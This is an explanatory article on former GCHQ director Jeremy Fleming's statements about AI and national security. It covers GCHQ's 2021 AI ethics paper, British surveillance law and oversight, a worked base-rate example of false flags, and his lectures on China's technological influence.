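# Jeremy Fleming on artificial intelligence and national security

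## Who Jeremy Fleming is and why a GCHQ director spoke about AI

Sir Jeremy Fleming is a former British intelligence officer who directed GCHQ, the United Kingdom's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, from April 2017 to May 2023. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic data. As director, Fleming gave speeches and wrote newspaper articles on what new technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), would mean for national security, and in 2021 GCHQ published a paper on the ethics of AI. He has continued to comment since leaving. Heads of intelligence agencies seldom speak in public. The IET's *GCHQ unveils AI cyber security system as UK enters moment of consequence* reported that his successor, Anne Keast-Butler, still called it "rare" for an agency head to do so when she lectured at Bletchley Park in 2026.

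Fleming read history at university, trained as a chartered accountant in the City of London and then applied for a secondment to the Ministry of Defence. He found out about when he started, in 1993, that the job was at MI5, the domestic security service, as he recalled in a podcast interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. He joined MI5's board in 2005 with responsibility for technology, moved to the Home Office to lead the rewriting of the counter-terrorism strategy, worked on MI5's preparations for the 2012 Olympics and became Deputy Director General in April 2013, according to the government's notice of his later promotion, *Foreign Secretary appoints new GCHQ Director*. He had managed technology for years, but he was not an engineer or a computer scientist. Although he had worked alongside GCHQ for two decades, he told the interviewers that he "hadn't the foggiest" how it worked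 when he got there.

### GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre

Britain has three main intelligence agencies. By Fleming's account, MI5 investigates and disrupts threats to the country, while MI6 and GCHQ mostly collect intelligence abroad, MI6 from human sources and GCHQ from electronic data. GCHQ's purposes under the Intelligence Services Act 1994 are to protect national security and the country's economic wellbeing, and to prevent and detect serious crime. GCHQ's 2021 paper *Pioneering a New National Security* divides the agency's work into counter-terrorism, cyber security, threats from hostile states, serious crime and support for military operations.

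All of this involves sifting large amounts of data for the little that matters. Fleming told his 2026 interviewers that electronic intelligence had grown more important and that the job of separating "the wheat from the chaff" had grown with it. The agency's interest in AI comes from this practical need and predates the recent excitement about chatbots by some years.

The cyber security work belongs to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that defends British networks and advises the public. The government created it in 2016, and the NCSC's *2018 Annual Review* (2018) gave its goal as making the UK "the safest place to live and work online". Fleming said in April 2018 that the centre had responded to more than 800 incidents in the previous year, far more than GCHQ had expected, and that a new filtering service had blocked government users from reaching over 2,000 malicious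 web domains in a single week. The NCSC has to talk to companies and households because it wants companies to report attacks and households to update their software. Pinsent Masons' *National Cyber Security Centre complementing GCHQ efforts to address UK's cyber risk* reported that Fleming acknowledged the need for this public role in a Daily Telegraph article, saying the NCSC had done work in public that GCHQ would have found "deeply challenging" to do itself.

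### Snowden, bulk powers and the 2016 Act

The intelligence side of the agency had a different reason to explain itself. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, gave journalists classified documents about the two agencies' surveillance programmes. The debate that followed in Britain was largely about bulk powers, which are legal powers to collect data in large volumes, mostly about people not under suspicion. Early in 2015 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against British intelligence agencies, ruled that GCHQ had unlawfully accessed millions of personal communications collected by the NSA, according to The Next Web (2015).

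Two reviews appeared that summer. David Anderson, a senior lawyer then serving as Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, published *A Question of Trust* (2015), a report of more than 370 pages. He found that the existing statute had been patched for so many years that only a few initiates could understand it. He called this "undemocratic, unnecessary and – in the long run – intolerable", a passage that the campaign group Privacy International quoted. He also wanted judges to have a larger part in overseeing interception. According to *Post-Snowden, UK watchdog issues online spying report* (2015), he wanted this partly because American technology companies would then be more likely to comply with British requests.

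The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, ran the other review, titled *A Democratic Licence to Operate* (RUSI, *Independent Surveillance Review Publishes Report*). Professional Security reported that the panel saw no evidence that the government knowingly broke the law in intercepting private communications, but found the legal framework unclear and out of date. Heather Brooke, a journalism professor on the panel, explained in *The Independent Surveillance Review Panel* (2015) that the panel could not judge whether bulk surveillance worked, because only people with a stake in its success held the data. She compared this to a drug company keeping its clinical trials totally secret.

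Parliament responded with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. According to the government's summary, *Investigatory Powers Bill*, the Act gathered the agencies' and the police's existing powers over communications into one law, introduced a "double lock" on interception warrants, and created an Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The European Court of Human Rights described how the double lock works for bulk warrants in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. The head of an intelligence service, or someone acting for that head, applies for the warrant, and a Secretary of State must personally decide whether it is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner must then approve the warrant before it is issued, applying the principles of judicial review, the standards by which courts test whether official decisions are lawful. Afterwards, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's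 Office (IPCO) audits how the agency has used the power.

GCHQ's analysts, too, have to apply the two legal tests on which the system depends, necessity and proportionality. GCHQ defines an activity as necessary if it meets a valid intelligence requirement under one of the agency's statutory purposes and there is no reasonable prospect of getting the information by other means. It defines an activity as proportionate if the value of the information justifies the intrusion and the intrusion is the least that will achieve the aim. Suppose an analyst wants a suspect's messages to learn which city he is in. The request fails the necessity test if that information is already available from an open source. If there is no other way to get it, but the request would also collect years of his family's correspondence, it probably fails the proportionality test.

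The Act did not end the dispute. Anderson reviewed the bulk powers again in 2016, and in Privacy International's *David Anderson QC's new report is an incomplete analysis of the case*, the group's general counsel, Caroline Wilson Palow, argued that he had not assessed proportionality. She said "mere usefulness" is not the legal test, since it would also justify random searches and universal identity cards. Her objection has some force. A judge who approves warrants one at a time can stop a bad application, but whether a democracy should hold such broad powers is for Parliament and the public to decide, and they see very little of the evidence.

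Fleming's answer to that problem was what he called the licence to operate, a phrase already used in the title of the RUSI report. In 2018 he welcomed the scrutiny of judges, the new Commissioner and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, saying that GCHQ needed this scrutiny to have "a valid licence to operate". He added that he had a supporting duty to be as transparent as he could without harming the agency's core mission. In 2026 he was still arguing that "the agencies have to earn their licence to operate" and should not take the public's trust for granted. He illustrated the older habits of secrecy with a story from his time running MI5's finances, when the government still hid the agencies' money in the budgets of the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. The budget holders in those departments had no idea what the money was for.

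Speaking in public is one part of earning that licence. A director can use a speech to explain which rules apply, but it cannot supply the data that Brooke found missing.

### What Fleming said in 2018 and 2019

Fleming gave his first public speech as director on 12 April 2018, at the NCSC's CYBERUK conference in Manchester. He described himself as an optimist "where technology is concerned" (GCHQ, *Speech at CyberUK18*, 2018). He said that he had not feared Isaac Asimov's rules of robotics, Skynet, the machine network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, or HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Asimov's rules differ from the other two examples because they are safeguards that protect people from robots. Tech Monitor (2018) fairly paraphrased Fleming as untroubled by "dystopian visions of technology out of control", but the quoted words are the reporter's.

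Fleming was troubled instead by hostile states, terrorists and criminals, who he said were "early adopters" of new products and often exploited tools that engineers had designed to make users safer, such as end-to-end encryption. The speech did not mention AI apart from the fictional machines. His examples of promising technology were data analytics in healthcare and social services, augmented reality and the coming 5G mobile networks. The speech is good evidence of his temperament but tells us little about any considered view he had of AI.

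Fleming named AI that August in an article for the Sunday Times. He listed it with data analysis, 5G, the internet of things and quantum computing as technologies that would "permeate all areas of human endeavour" and could also help terrorists, hostile states and criminals (quoted in Hellard, *GCHQ*, ITPro). He asked for "honest, mature conversations" about the effect of such technologies on society "while systems are being developed, not afterwards". His reason came from cyber security. Engineers had often "bolted on" security as new risks emerged, he wrote, but that approach no longer worked when products moved so quickly from development to deployment (quoted in Security Cleared Jobs, *New systems need to be security focused throughout developments, says GCHQ boss*, 2018).

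In *5G could open us up to digital terrorism*, Davies (2018) agreed with Fleming about building security in from the start but pointed out that the industry had heard this for years. He also read the friendly talk of "collaboration" and "public debate" as a case for more access to people's digital lives. There was some basis for this, since Fleming's own agency had an interest in the debate he was calling for. Fleming's article also proposed that companies and governments agree on "responsible access" to protected data, without back doors or skeleton keys. Davies noted that nobody had yet produced a sensible way of doing this.

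The advice to talk early applies particularly to AI because of how engineers build it. Most current AI relies on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. In GCHQ's example, a developer collects scans of patients' retinas, and a specialist labels each one as healthy or diseased. The software repeatedly predicts a label for each scan, compares it with the specialist's label and adjusts itself. The developer then tests the resulting model on labelled scans not used in training. If it performs well, doctors can use it to decide which patients to see first.

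The model depends heavily on its training data, so if the scans came mostly from one group of patients, it may do worse on others. This is hard to fix once a hospital relies on the model. The most capable models also have a "black box" problem. They pass data through many layers of simple connected units, and even their developers may be unable to explain why a particular scan was classified as diseased. A doctor can examine the eye again, but an intelligence analyst whose software has flagged a person has to justify any further intrusion as necessary and proportionate, and the model's output is a poor justification if nobody can explain it.

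Fleming's lecture in Singapore in February 2019, for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, dealt with states. It introduced his idea of cyber power, which Computer Weekly's *Cyber power needs wider discussion, says GCHQ director* quotes at length. In his definition a nation is a cyber power if it can direct or influence the behaviour of others in cyberspace, and it needs three things to do so:

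- world-class protection for its citizens, businesses and institutions, which he called protecting "the digital homeland";
- legal, ethical and regulatory regimes that foster public trust;
- the ability, in extremis and within international law, to "disrupt, deny or even destroy".

Fleming placed public trust beside defence and attack, which turned the licence to operate from a domestic obligation into a part of national strength. The idea is attractive but hard to prove, since several of the states he criticised for hacking in the same lecture, including China and Russia, influence others in cyberspace without much regard for public trust. His definition is probably best read as a statement of what a *responsible* cyber power should be. The Register's *China's tech giants are a security threat to the UK* (2019) criticised the definition for a different reason, arguing that "digital homeland"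 implied an internet with national borders, which was closer to Chinese and Russian thinking than to the traditional Western view.

Fleming's most quoted remark on ethics comes from the same lecture. He said GCHQ's analysts constantly hear that it is not enough to be able to do something, or even for it to be legal: "it must also be right". GCHQ repeated the line in its 2021 paper. Capability and legality are comparatively easy to check, and judges and IPCO oversee compliance with the law. For judging whether something is right, the paper points to an Ethics Counsellor, a senior civil servant who has advised staff since 2014 and keeps GCHQ's board informed of concerns. Because this role is internal, outsiders have little means of knowing how often something has been judged wrong.

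### How far a director's words go

A director's speech expresses his judgement and serves his agency's purposes, but it is not binding. An agency's policy sets rules for staff, and an auditor can check whether they follow them. A technical finding rests on tests or evidence that other specialists could examine. Fleming's statements often mix the three, and the Singapore lecture is a useful case for distinguishing them.

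Fleming told his audience that British oversight of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, had revealed "significant problems" with the company's cyber security practices. This technical finding came from an oversight regime in which GCHQ had a role. He also called China's place in globalised technology "a first order strategic challenge", which was his own assessment and could not be confirmed or refuted by inspecting equipment. Whether to allow Huawei into Britain's 5G networks was a policy decision for the government, and Fleming was careful to say that ministers had not yet made it. The finding concerned poor security practice rather than espionage, so it was narrower than much of the coverage implied. The Register noted that no concrete evidence of a deliberate back door in Huawei's equipment had emerged.

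In other cases, readers have only Fleming's judgement to go on. In his 2018 speech, he disclosed that GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence had run a major offensive cyber campaign against Daesh (Islamic State). He said he thought it had worked, and that at times in 2017 the group had found it almost impossible to spread propaganda through its normal channels. But he gave no measurements, and much of the campaign was too sensitive to discuss. Few people were better placed to judge the results, but he also led one of the organisations that had carried out the campaign.

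Some of the more specific statements about AI in this period came from Fleming's officials. RUSI's *A New Generation of Intelligence* records that Paul Killworth, a deputy director at GCHQ, spoke on the record at RUSI in January 2019 about how AI could make intelligence work more effective and efficient, and about the legal and ethical questions it raised. That October, he and Jo Cavan, GCHQ's director of strategy, policy and engagement, published *GCHQ embraces AI, but not as a black box* (2019). They argued that AI could help to keep societies safe only if its users dealt adequately with bias and transparency.

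## The 2021 GCHQ paper on the ethics of AI

On 25 February 2021 GCHQ published *Pioneering a New National Security*, which set out how the agency meant to use AI and the limits it would place on itself. Fleming signed the foreword. The rest of the paper is unsigned and contains nearly all the commitments GCHQ could later be held to.

In the foreword, Fleming recalled that soon after his appointment he asked to meet some of the agency's best data scientists, who showed him "eye-opening" examples. He expected AI to help analysts cope with growing volumes of data and make better decisions faster. He also asked how to stop AI systems from reproducing discrimination that already exists in society, but he left the question open and said the paper could only "begin a conversation". The promises about what the software could do and who would check it were GCHQ's. Fleming was answerable for them as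 director, but he did not make them himself in the foreword.

### Four uses, all in the conditional

GCHQ gave examples of how AI might help it in four areas. In cyber defence, AI could look for unusual activity across networks, recognise malicious programs sooner and help to trace them to their source. To counter online child sexual abuse, it could search chat rooms for signs of grooming, link the disguised accounts of a single offender and spare analysts from looking at some of the worst images. To counter trafficking, it could map criminal networks, follow payments through long chains of transactions and predict deliveries of illegal cargo. To counter disinformation from foreign states, it could check claims against trusted sources, detect faked video and audio, and identify "troll farms", organisations that employ people to post provocative material.

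GCHQ presented these as things AI could do, not as a record of deployment. The agency was using some AI by then, since Fleming had seen examples of existing work and GCHQ wrote that its investment in cloud computing was "already yielding new operational capabilities". But the examples don't show which tools existed or how often they were wrong. Counter-terrorism, which comes first in GCHQ's list of its missions, has no set of examples. Research that GCHQ had paid for gave reasons to be careful about using AI in that area.

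### The RUSI study and augmented intelligence

GCHQ had commissioned RUSI to study how British intelligence agencies might use AI, and *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020) reported the results in April 2020. The study, which GCHQ called independent, relied mainly on confidential interviews and focus groups, so outsiders cannot check many of its findings. Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva also removed or reworded some sensitive content in consultation with their project partners, though they stated that this had not affected their conclusions. Readers can still examine their reasoning, and the most important part of it draws on published research.

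That part concerns behavioural analytics, the use of software to predict what a particular person will do. Babuta and colleagues concluded that it was "neither feasible nor desirable" to build AI systems for this purpose, for instance to assess who might commit a terrorist attack. Terrorist violence is rare, so software has little historical data to learn from, and past attackers differ so much in background and motive that no consistent profile has emerged. They also cited a large study in which many research teams tried to predict how people's lives would turn out. Even with rich data and machine learning, the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark.

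Babuta and colleagues also reported evidence in favour of statistical prediction. Research going back to the 1950s has found that statistical forecasts usually beat the unstructured judgement of professionals in many fields. David Anderson, who had reviewed the 2017 attacks in London and Manchester, wrote in 2019 that behavioural analytics was "here to stay" and might turn up suspects whom the authorities would otherwise have missed. Babuta and colleagues replied that average accuracy across a population is misleading when the question is about one individual, and that assessments of violence work better when they include some professional judgement. This supports combining software with people, but it does not show that an analyst working alone would do better than the software.

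They recommended augmented intelligence, in which software collects relevant material from several sources and flags what looks significant, and a human analyst decides what it means. They supported this partly with an article by staff at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and so has a commercial interest in the idea. GCHQ adopted the recommendation in 2021, writing that AI was "not yet sophisticated enough to be trusted to make independent decisions" about individuals, which allows for a later change of policy.

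### From training data to an analyst's decision

GCHQ's commitments are easier to follow if one applies them to a single task. Take a tool that searches messages for signs that an adult is grooming a child. Under the 2021 paper, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. Developers want to train the tool on operational data, meaning data that GCHQ has gathered in its work. Staff must first assess whether this use is necessary and proportionate.
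2. The developers write down what fairness would mean for this tool, then train and test it. They also record a plan for maintaining it, because a model's performance can decline as the world changes.
3. Before anyone runs the finished tool on operational datasets, staff make a second assessment. A tool that GCHQ trained on a small set of messages may be disproportionate when it searches a much larger one.
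4. The tool flags some accounts. It takes no action against anyone.
5. An analyst examines the flagged material alongside other evidence, with the tool's margin of error in view, and decides whether to go further.
6. IPCO can audit the assessments.

The British government described a related safeguard to the European Court of Human Rights, in a case about bulk interception. Before examining any communications data, which shows who contacted whom and when but not what they said, an analyst had to record why this was necessary and proportionate. Analysts could make several thousand queries of such data in a week, and the government argued that a minister could not approve each one in advance. Much therefore depends on the later audit. Babuta and colleagues noted that IPCO, in its 2018 inspection of GCHQ, concluded that the analysts' written justifications met the required standard. They also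 noted that IPCO reprimanded MI5 in 2019 for "unlawful" handling of personal data, and later praised its efforts to put this right. Written justifications do not show an auditor whether the software behind a query works properly. Babuta and colleagues argued that overseers need technical expertise of their own to judge that.

GCHQ made an exception to human review for cyber defence. An attack on a network can do its damage in seconds, and GCHQ observed that few analysts would want a firewall to wait for someone to confirm its decision. The exception is sensible for blocking suspicious traffic, since a mistake usually interrupts a legitimate connection that an engineer can restore. It is less obviously sensible for stronger measures. GCHQ's own examples of cyber defence included helping to attribute malicious software and "take down its sources", and a server that an attacker has hijacked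 may belong to a hospital or a small business. The paper sets no boundary between the defensive steps that software may take alone and those that need a person. Its summary also states, without any exception, that AI will support decisions "rather than determining" them, which is accurate for GCHQ's judgements about individuals but too broad for the whole policy.

### What human review can and cannot fix

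A hypothetical example, which does not describe any real GCHQ tool, illustrates the case for human review. Suppose that 1,000 out of 1,000,000 accounts are of genuine interest, and that a tool catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The tool would flag 950 accounts of genuine interest and 9,990 others.

| | Of interest | Not of interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
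| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are right, or about 9%. People of no interest outnumber the others by 999 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more flags than the genuine cases do. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. It gets worse as the thing sought becomes rarer, which is one reason counter-terrorism is such a hard case. With 100 accounts of interest instead of 1,000, the same tool would produce 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% would be right.

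The tool is still useful because it cuts a million accounts to about 11,000. An analyst who opens a flagged account is some 87 times more likely to find something than one who picks an account at random. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, the whole list takes about 1,800 hours, roughly a working year for one person. That is a lot of work, but acting automatically on every flag would be indefensible.

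However, review does not catch the 50 accounts that the tool missed, because nobody looks at them. It also depends on analysts being willing to disagree with the software. Babuta and colleagues warned that users may defer to an algorithm until the decision is effectively automated. If analysts in the example accept every correct flag and one in ten of the false ones, 999 people of no interest will go forward for further investigation, more than the 950 who should.

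Even a perfect reviewer has to look at the 9,990 wrongly flagged accounts to clear them. That review is itself an intrusion, and its victims will probably never know about it. GCHQ acknowledged a dispute about how to count such intrusion. Some people argue that AI protects privacy because analysts see less personal data, while others fear that several systems working together could intrude more than any one of them alone. Babuta and colleagues added that AI may lead agencies to process material they previously lacked the staff or technology to examine. Comparing the tool with a human who reads all million accounts therefore understates the intrusion, since without the tool nobody would have read most of them. A serious proportionality assessment would need an estimate of the number of false flags before the tool is used. GCHQ promised that analysts would be able to see margins of error, but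 it did not promise to publish them.

### Ethical commitments and human rights law

GCHQ grouped its other commitments under fairness, empowerment, transparency and privacy. On fairness, it distinguished between biased data, biased choices by designers and unfair results, and said it would be able to show that it had taken steps against bias. Empowerment meant teaching staff, including senior leaders, how AI works and what ethical problems it raises. On privacy, GCHQ relied mainly on the two assessments and IPCO.

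The commitment on transparency was more cautious than what the GCHQ officials Cavan and Killworth had written sixteen months earlier. Using the example of software that decides which seized media an analyst should examine first, they wanted GCHQ to be able to explain the algorithm, including its mathematics and data, and to justify the result. They expected controls on "black boxes", however powerful. In 2021 GCHQ accepted that it could not always explain an advanced model's conclusions, and it put more weight on testing whether the model was reliable. It would use techniques for explaining models "where appropriate". This was realistic because those techniques were immature, but a model's average reliability does little to explain why the software picked out a particular person.

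GCHQ planned four measures to put the commitments into practice. It would write an AI Ethical Code of Practice, consisting of an internal policy for developers and guidance on following it. It would train staff at every level and recruit more diverse teams. It would also revise its internal governance to cover the whole life of an AI system, with a route for referring new or difficult uses upwards.

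Critics writing for about:intel, the website that had published Cavan and Killworth, welcomed the paper as a deliberate move towards openness but thought it should have been based on human rights law. GCHQ had written that fairness is hard to define but that "we all know when we experience it". The critics objected that ethics of this kind has no agreed definition of harm and no procedure for dealing with it, whereas human rights law has both. A lawyer can ask which rights a tool affects, whether the interference is lawful and what remedy a victim has. The critics wanted to keep ethics but place it within that legal framework, and they recommended assessing each tool's effect on the full range of rights. They also noted that GCHQ concentrated on privacy and treated discrimination mainly as an ethical problem.

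The critics' second objection concerned the word "necessary". European human rights law requires a measure to be "necessary in a democratic society", but GCHQ told analysts to ask whether there was any other reasonable way to get the information. The critics pointed out that an AI tool might be the only way to learn something and still be incompatible with democratic principles.

GCHQ partly answers this criticism in the paper, which requires a separate test of proportionality and elsewhere mentions legitimate aims in a democratic society. An analyst who followed both tests would reject some of the uses that worried the critics. But GCHQ described proportionality as a "case-by-case balance", and the harm in the base-rate example is spread over thousands of cases. Each look at a wrongly flagged account may seem minor. The wider democratic test is supposed to catch the cumulative effect on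 people's willingness to speak freely or join an organisation. GCHQ did not explain how anyone would assess that effect, so the critics were right on this point.

### The Strasbourg judgment and the 2024 amendments

In the paper, GCHQ called the rules and oversight that govern its work "rigorous and world-class" and quoted Joe Cannataci, the United Nations Special Rapporteur for Privacy, who had praised British controls in 2018. Three months after the paper appeared, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* that Britain's bulk interception system had violated the right to privacy.

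The ruling is less damaging to GCHQ's claim than it first seems. As the European Court of Human Rights' *UK surveillance regime* (2021), its press release on the case, makes clear, the findings relate solely to the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which Parliament had already replaced with the 2016 Act. The judges did not object to bulk interception as such. They found three defects in the old system:

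- A minister authorised the warrants, and no body independent of the government did.
- Applications for warrants did not state the categories of search terms that analysts would use.
- Analysts needed no prior internal authorisation for search terms linked to a particular person, such as an email address.

The Court also found too little protection for confidential journalistic material, and held that British oversight, though valuable, could not make up for these gaps. GCHQ could reasonably reply that it was praising the newer law. But a lower chamber of the same court had found violations under the 2000 Act in September 2018, and the paper could have mentioned that ruling when it quoted Cannataci's compliment from the same year.

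Whether the 2016 Act repairs the first defect is open to argument. In the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021), the legal scholar Nora Ni Loideain argued that the Act's double lock falls short because the Secretary of State still makes the decision. She concluded that the judgment "calls into question" the Act's compatibility with the Convention. Her argument seems too strong, since the Judicial Commissioner, who is outside the government, now has a veto. How much protection the veto gives depends on how closely the Commissioner reviews the minister's reasons, which the judgment did not settle.

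The most useful part of the judgment for AI is the Court's account of how interference with privacy grows at each stage, from the first collection of data, through automatic searching, to examination by an analyst and later use. The need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst examines the material. On this reasoning, the 9,990 people wrongly flagged in the example suffer more interference than the 989,010 whom the software passed over, but the second group still suffers some. The Court also required an assessment of necessity and proportionality at every stage, so GCHQ's plan for two separate assessments looks well judged.

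The 2016 Act contains no restrictions or safeguards specific to AI, as RUSI pointed out in 2019. GCHQ presented this as a strength and called the law "technology neutral". The drawback, according to Babuta and colleagues, is that the authorisation process mainly covers how data is collected and covers much less of what analysts do with it afterwards.

Parliament later loosened the rules for some of the data that agencies can use to train AI. A bulk personal dataset holds information about many people, most of them of no interest to the agencies, and the 2016 Act requires a warrant to keep and examine one. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 created a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. The head of an agency, or someone acting on their behalf, can authorise the use of such a dataset. Once a Judicial Commissioner has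 approved a category, the agency can add more datasets of that kind without seeking a judge's approval each time. This makes sense for published material that any company could use, but intrusion depends on context. Machine learning is good at combining data, and IPCO's technical advisers had warned in 2018 that the effect of holding data varies with the other data available to combine with it.

### What has aged

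GCHQ wrote in 2021 that existing AI could handle only "very limited, tightly-defined problems" and needed human support to do so. This was a common view. A year earlier, Babuta and colleagues had cited GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, as a sign of rapid progress, but had judged that human-like general AI was many decades away. The description of AI as narrow is now out of date.

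Fleming's successor, Anne Keast-Butler, described a very different situation in her lecture at Bletchley Park on 27 May 2026, published in full in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up 'hybrid activity' against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026). She said that GCHQ was "embedding frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, "deeper into our operations". Two uses she mentioned, translating foreign languages and finding "needles in haystacks", can fit the 2021 policy if an analyst still makes the decisions. The base-rate problem also remains. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but in the earlier example it could wrongly flag only about one in 1,050 uninteresting accounts if half its flags were to be right.

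Keast-Butler said that GCHQ had drawn up a blueprint for a national cyber defence capability built on agentic AI, which can carry out a series of actions without a person directing each one. The 2021 paper's exception for machine speed was about a firewall. A national system of AI agents would make far more decisions under the same exception, which makes it more urgent to decide which steps require a person.

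Keast-Butler also spoke of new partnerships with frontier AI laboratories. GCHQ had planned its code of practice for its own software developers, who could choose training data and document what they had done. If the agency adopts a model that a company has already trained, its staff can test the model's behaviour but may know little about its training data. The assessment before training would then cover only what GCHQ adds. Keast-Butler said the agency was using frontier AI "responsibly and ethically", but she did not mention the code of practice or say how anyone had checked compliance with it.

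## The 2021 and 2022 lectures on China and technology

Two months after GCHQ published its paper on the ethics of using AI in its own work, Fleming gave the Vincent Briscoe Lecture for Imperial College London, speaking online from Cheltenham on 23 April 2021. In that lecture and in RUSI's Annual Security Lecture on 11 October 2022, he argued that China could gain power over other countries by making the technology they depend on. He hardly mentioned AI, but the argument matters more for AI now than it did then, because American companies have begun to build their services on Chinese models.

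### The Imperial College lecture

Fleming (2021), in *Director’s 2021 Vincent Briscoe Lecture*, began with some history. The West had led most technological development, the profits had paid for the next round of research, and countries with shared values had agreed on standards that the whole world then used. He thought this era was over. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Significant technology leadership is moving East."
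2. Makers build their values into their products, and into technical standards, the agreed specifications that let equipment from different makers work together.
3. A country that comes to rely on those products and standards gives their maker some control over it.
4. China's government has a competing vision of cyberspace, and it uses every arm of the state to influence design and dominate markets.

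He concluded that unless Britain and its allies acted, the West would no longer shape or control the technologies its prosperity and security would depend on. Most newspapers quoted his description of this as a "moment of reckoning".

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Fleming supported mainly with a comparison. He said the threat from Russia was like a vulnerability in one app on a phone, "potentially serious, but you can probably use an alternative", while China's size and technological weight gave it "the potential to control the global operating system". An operating system is the software that determines what each app may do and what data it can reach. Its maker can change it with an update, and a user who dislikes it has few alternatives. The comparison is therefore about how hard a problem is to escape. Fleming still called Russia the most acute threat to Britain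 at the time.

Britain had already faced some of this difficulty. In 2020 the government ordered telecoms companies to remove Huawei's equipment from the 5G network by 2027, as Jill Lawless of the Associated Press recalled. But a costly removal does not show that the supplier controlled anything in the meantime. The maker of a phone's operating system keeps control after the sale because it can still send updates. Whether the maker of a payment system or an AI model keeps similar control depends on the product, and Fleming did not discuss this.

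His evidence for the first step was also weak. He said that 63% of the world's people were online and that Asia had more than half of all internet users, but those figures show who uses technology and give little indication of who leads in making it. In 2022 he gave a better figure, that China accounted for 43% of the world's patent applications in 2019, though this counts filings regardless of what the inventions were worth. The second step is easier to accept, though it applies to Western firms too. Fleming acknowledged that companies shape standards to suit their commercial interests, which sometimes conflict with those of ordinary citizens.

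In response, he sorted technologies into a pyramid. At the top are a very few that Britain must own outright, such as parts of the cryptography that protects its most sensitive information. Below them is a broader group for which Britain should encourage several suppliers, preferably in countries that share its values. For everything else, it should use its buying power to get consumers good and safe products. The top level is hard to maintain. The Stack's *The UK is a "big animal in the digital world"* (2021) noted that the small private firms behind Britain's sovereign cryptography are banned from exporting some products and depend on irregular government orders. Fleming called this "difficult space for Governments".

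### The RUSI lecture and the Party's fear

Eighteen months later, Fleming (2022) added an account of China's motives in *If China is the Question, What is the Answer?* He argued that China's leaders believe their strength comes from a closed, one-party system, so they seek advantage through scale and control and see other countries as potential adversaries or client states. He said this confidence hides a fear of China's own citizens, free speech, free trade and open technical standards. In his account, this fear leads the Party to use technology to control people at home, and the same habits of control shape the technology it builds and promotes abroad.

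Motives are difficult to verify, and Lawless noted that GCHQ did not disclose the sources of its intelligence. But Fleming told his audience that they did not need GCHQ's secrets to see the problem, so it is fair to judge his four main cases on public information.

The first was New IP, a proposal to redesign the rules by which the internet addresses and delivers data. Fleming said China submitted it in 2018 to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecoms standards. He argued that it would make networks less compatible with one another and shift control from the present mix of companies, engineers, civil society and governments towards governments alone, which could then track people more easily. The proposal appeared to come from Chinese industry, but Fleming inferred that the state was behind it because big Chinese technology companies are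 "rarely allowed to move in this space" without the Party's direction. That inference is reasonable given how such companies generally behave, but he offered no evidence specific to New IP. He also said that the proposal had not caught on. It is therefore good evidence that someone in China wanted to change the internet's foundations, and that other countries could prevent this.

Fleming's second case was the digital currency that China's central bank was introducing. He said that the way the bank was doing so allowed the state to monitor citizens and forced companies to use the service. Others can check these claims, which are about the present. He also speculated that the currency "might, in future" let China partly evade sanctions like those on Russia, but Lawless's report described this as something China was already seeking to do.

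BeiDou, the third, is China's satellite navigation system, a rival to the American GPS. Fleming said that the Party had used every lever to make Chinese citizens and businesses adopt it and to build it into exports to more than 120 countries. He conceded that on its own this "might just feel like sharp-elbowed competition", but said it looked like part of a strategy given the motives he had described. BeiDou was supposed to help establish those motives, so a listener who doubted them has no reason to see it differently from Galileo, the European Union's own system, which Europeans built partly to avoid relying on America. Fleming also said that many believe China is building anti-satellite weapons. That is a separate programme, although Lawless reported the remark as a claim about BeiDou. Fleming mentioned fears that the technology could track individuals, but an ordinary navigation receiver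 only picks up signals, so tracking someone requires a device that also transmits its position.

Fleming discussed smart cities, which use sensors and data to run traffic, energy and other services, in both lectures. In 2021 he said that they should know "everything about things, but nothing about individuals", and worried that Britain might import systems designed to collect data intrusively. In 2022 he worried more about poorer countries, and cited large Chinese loans to the Solomon Islands for Chinese technology. He suggested that in a crisis Beijing could exploit data taken secretly from such client states or demand their votes in international bodies. His third step is most plausible for smart cities, because a city usually needs its supplier to maintain the system for years. But he named no city where a supplier had abused its position, and he did not identify the votes that he said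 China had already influenced.

Fleming wanted Britain and its allies to compete with China by offering poorer countries practical, affordable alternatives, backed by international funding or private investment, and to keep working together on standards. He called for heavy investment in quantum computing. He also warned that any conflict in Taiwan would directly affect British security, because Britain could not recreate Taiwan's capacity to make advanced chips. He said companies and universities should protect their research and manage the risks of dealing with China. But the lecture was not "a call to exclude or marginalise China – even if we could", he said, and China would do well to take a responsible part in the global system.

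### AI in the two lectures

Fleming mentioned AI three times in the Imperial lecture, always in passing. He said GCHQ had joined public debates about the ethics of AI, he listed AI among British innovations, and he named it alongside cyber security and quantum computing when he asked scientists for help. He did not mention AI in the RUSI lecture.

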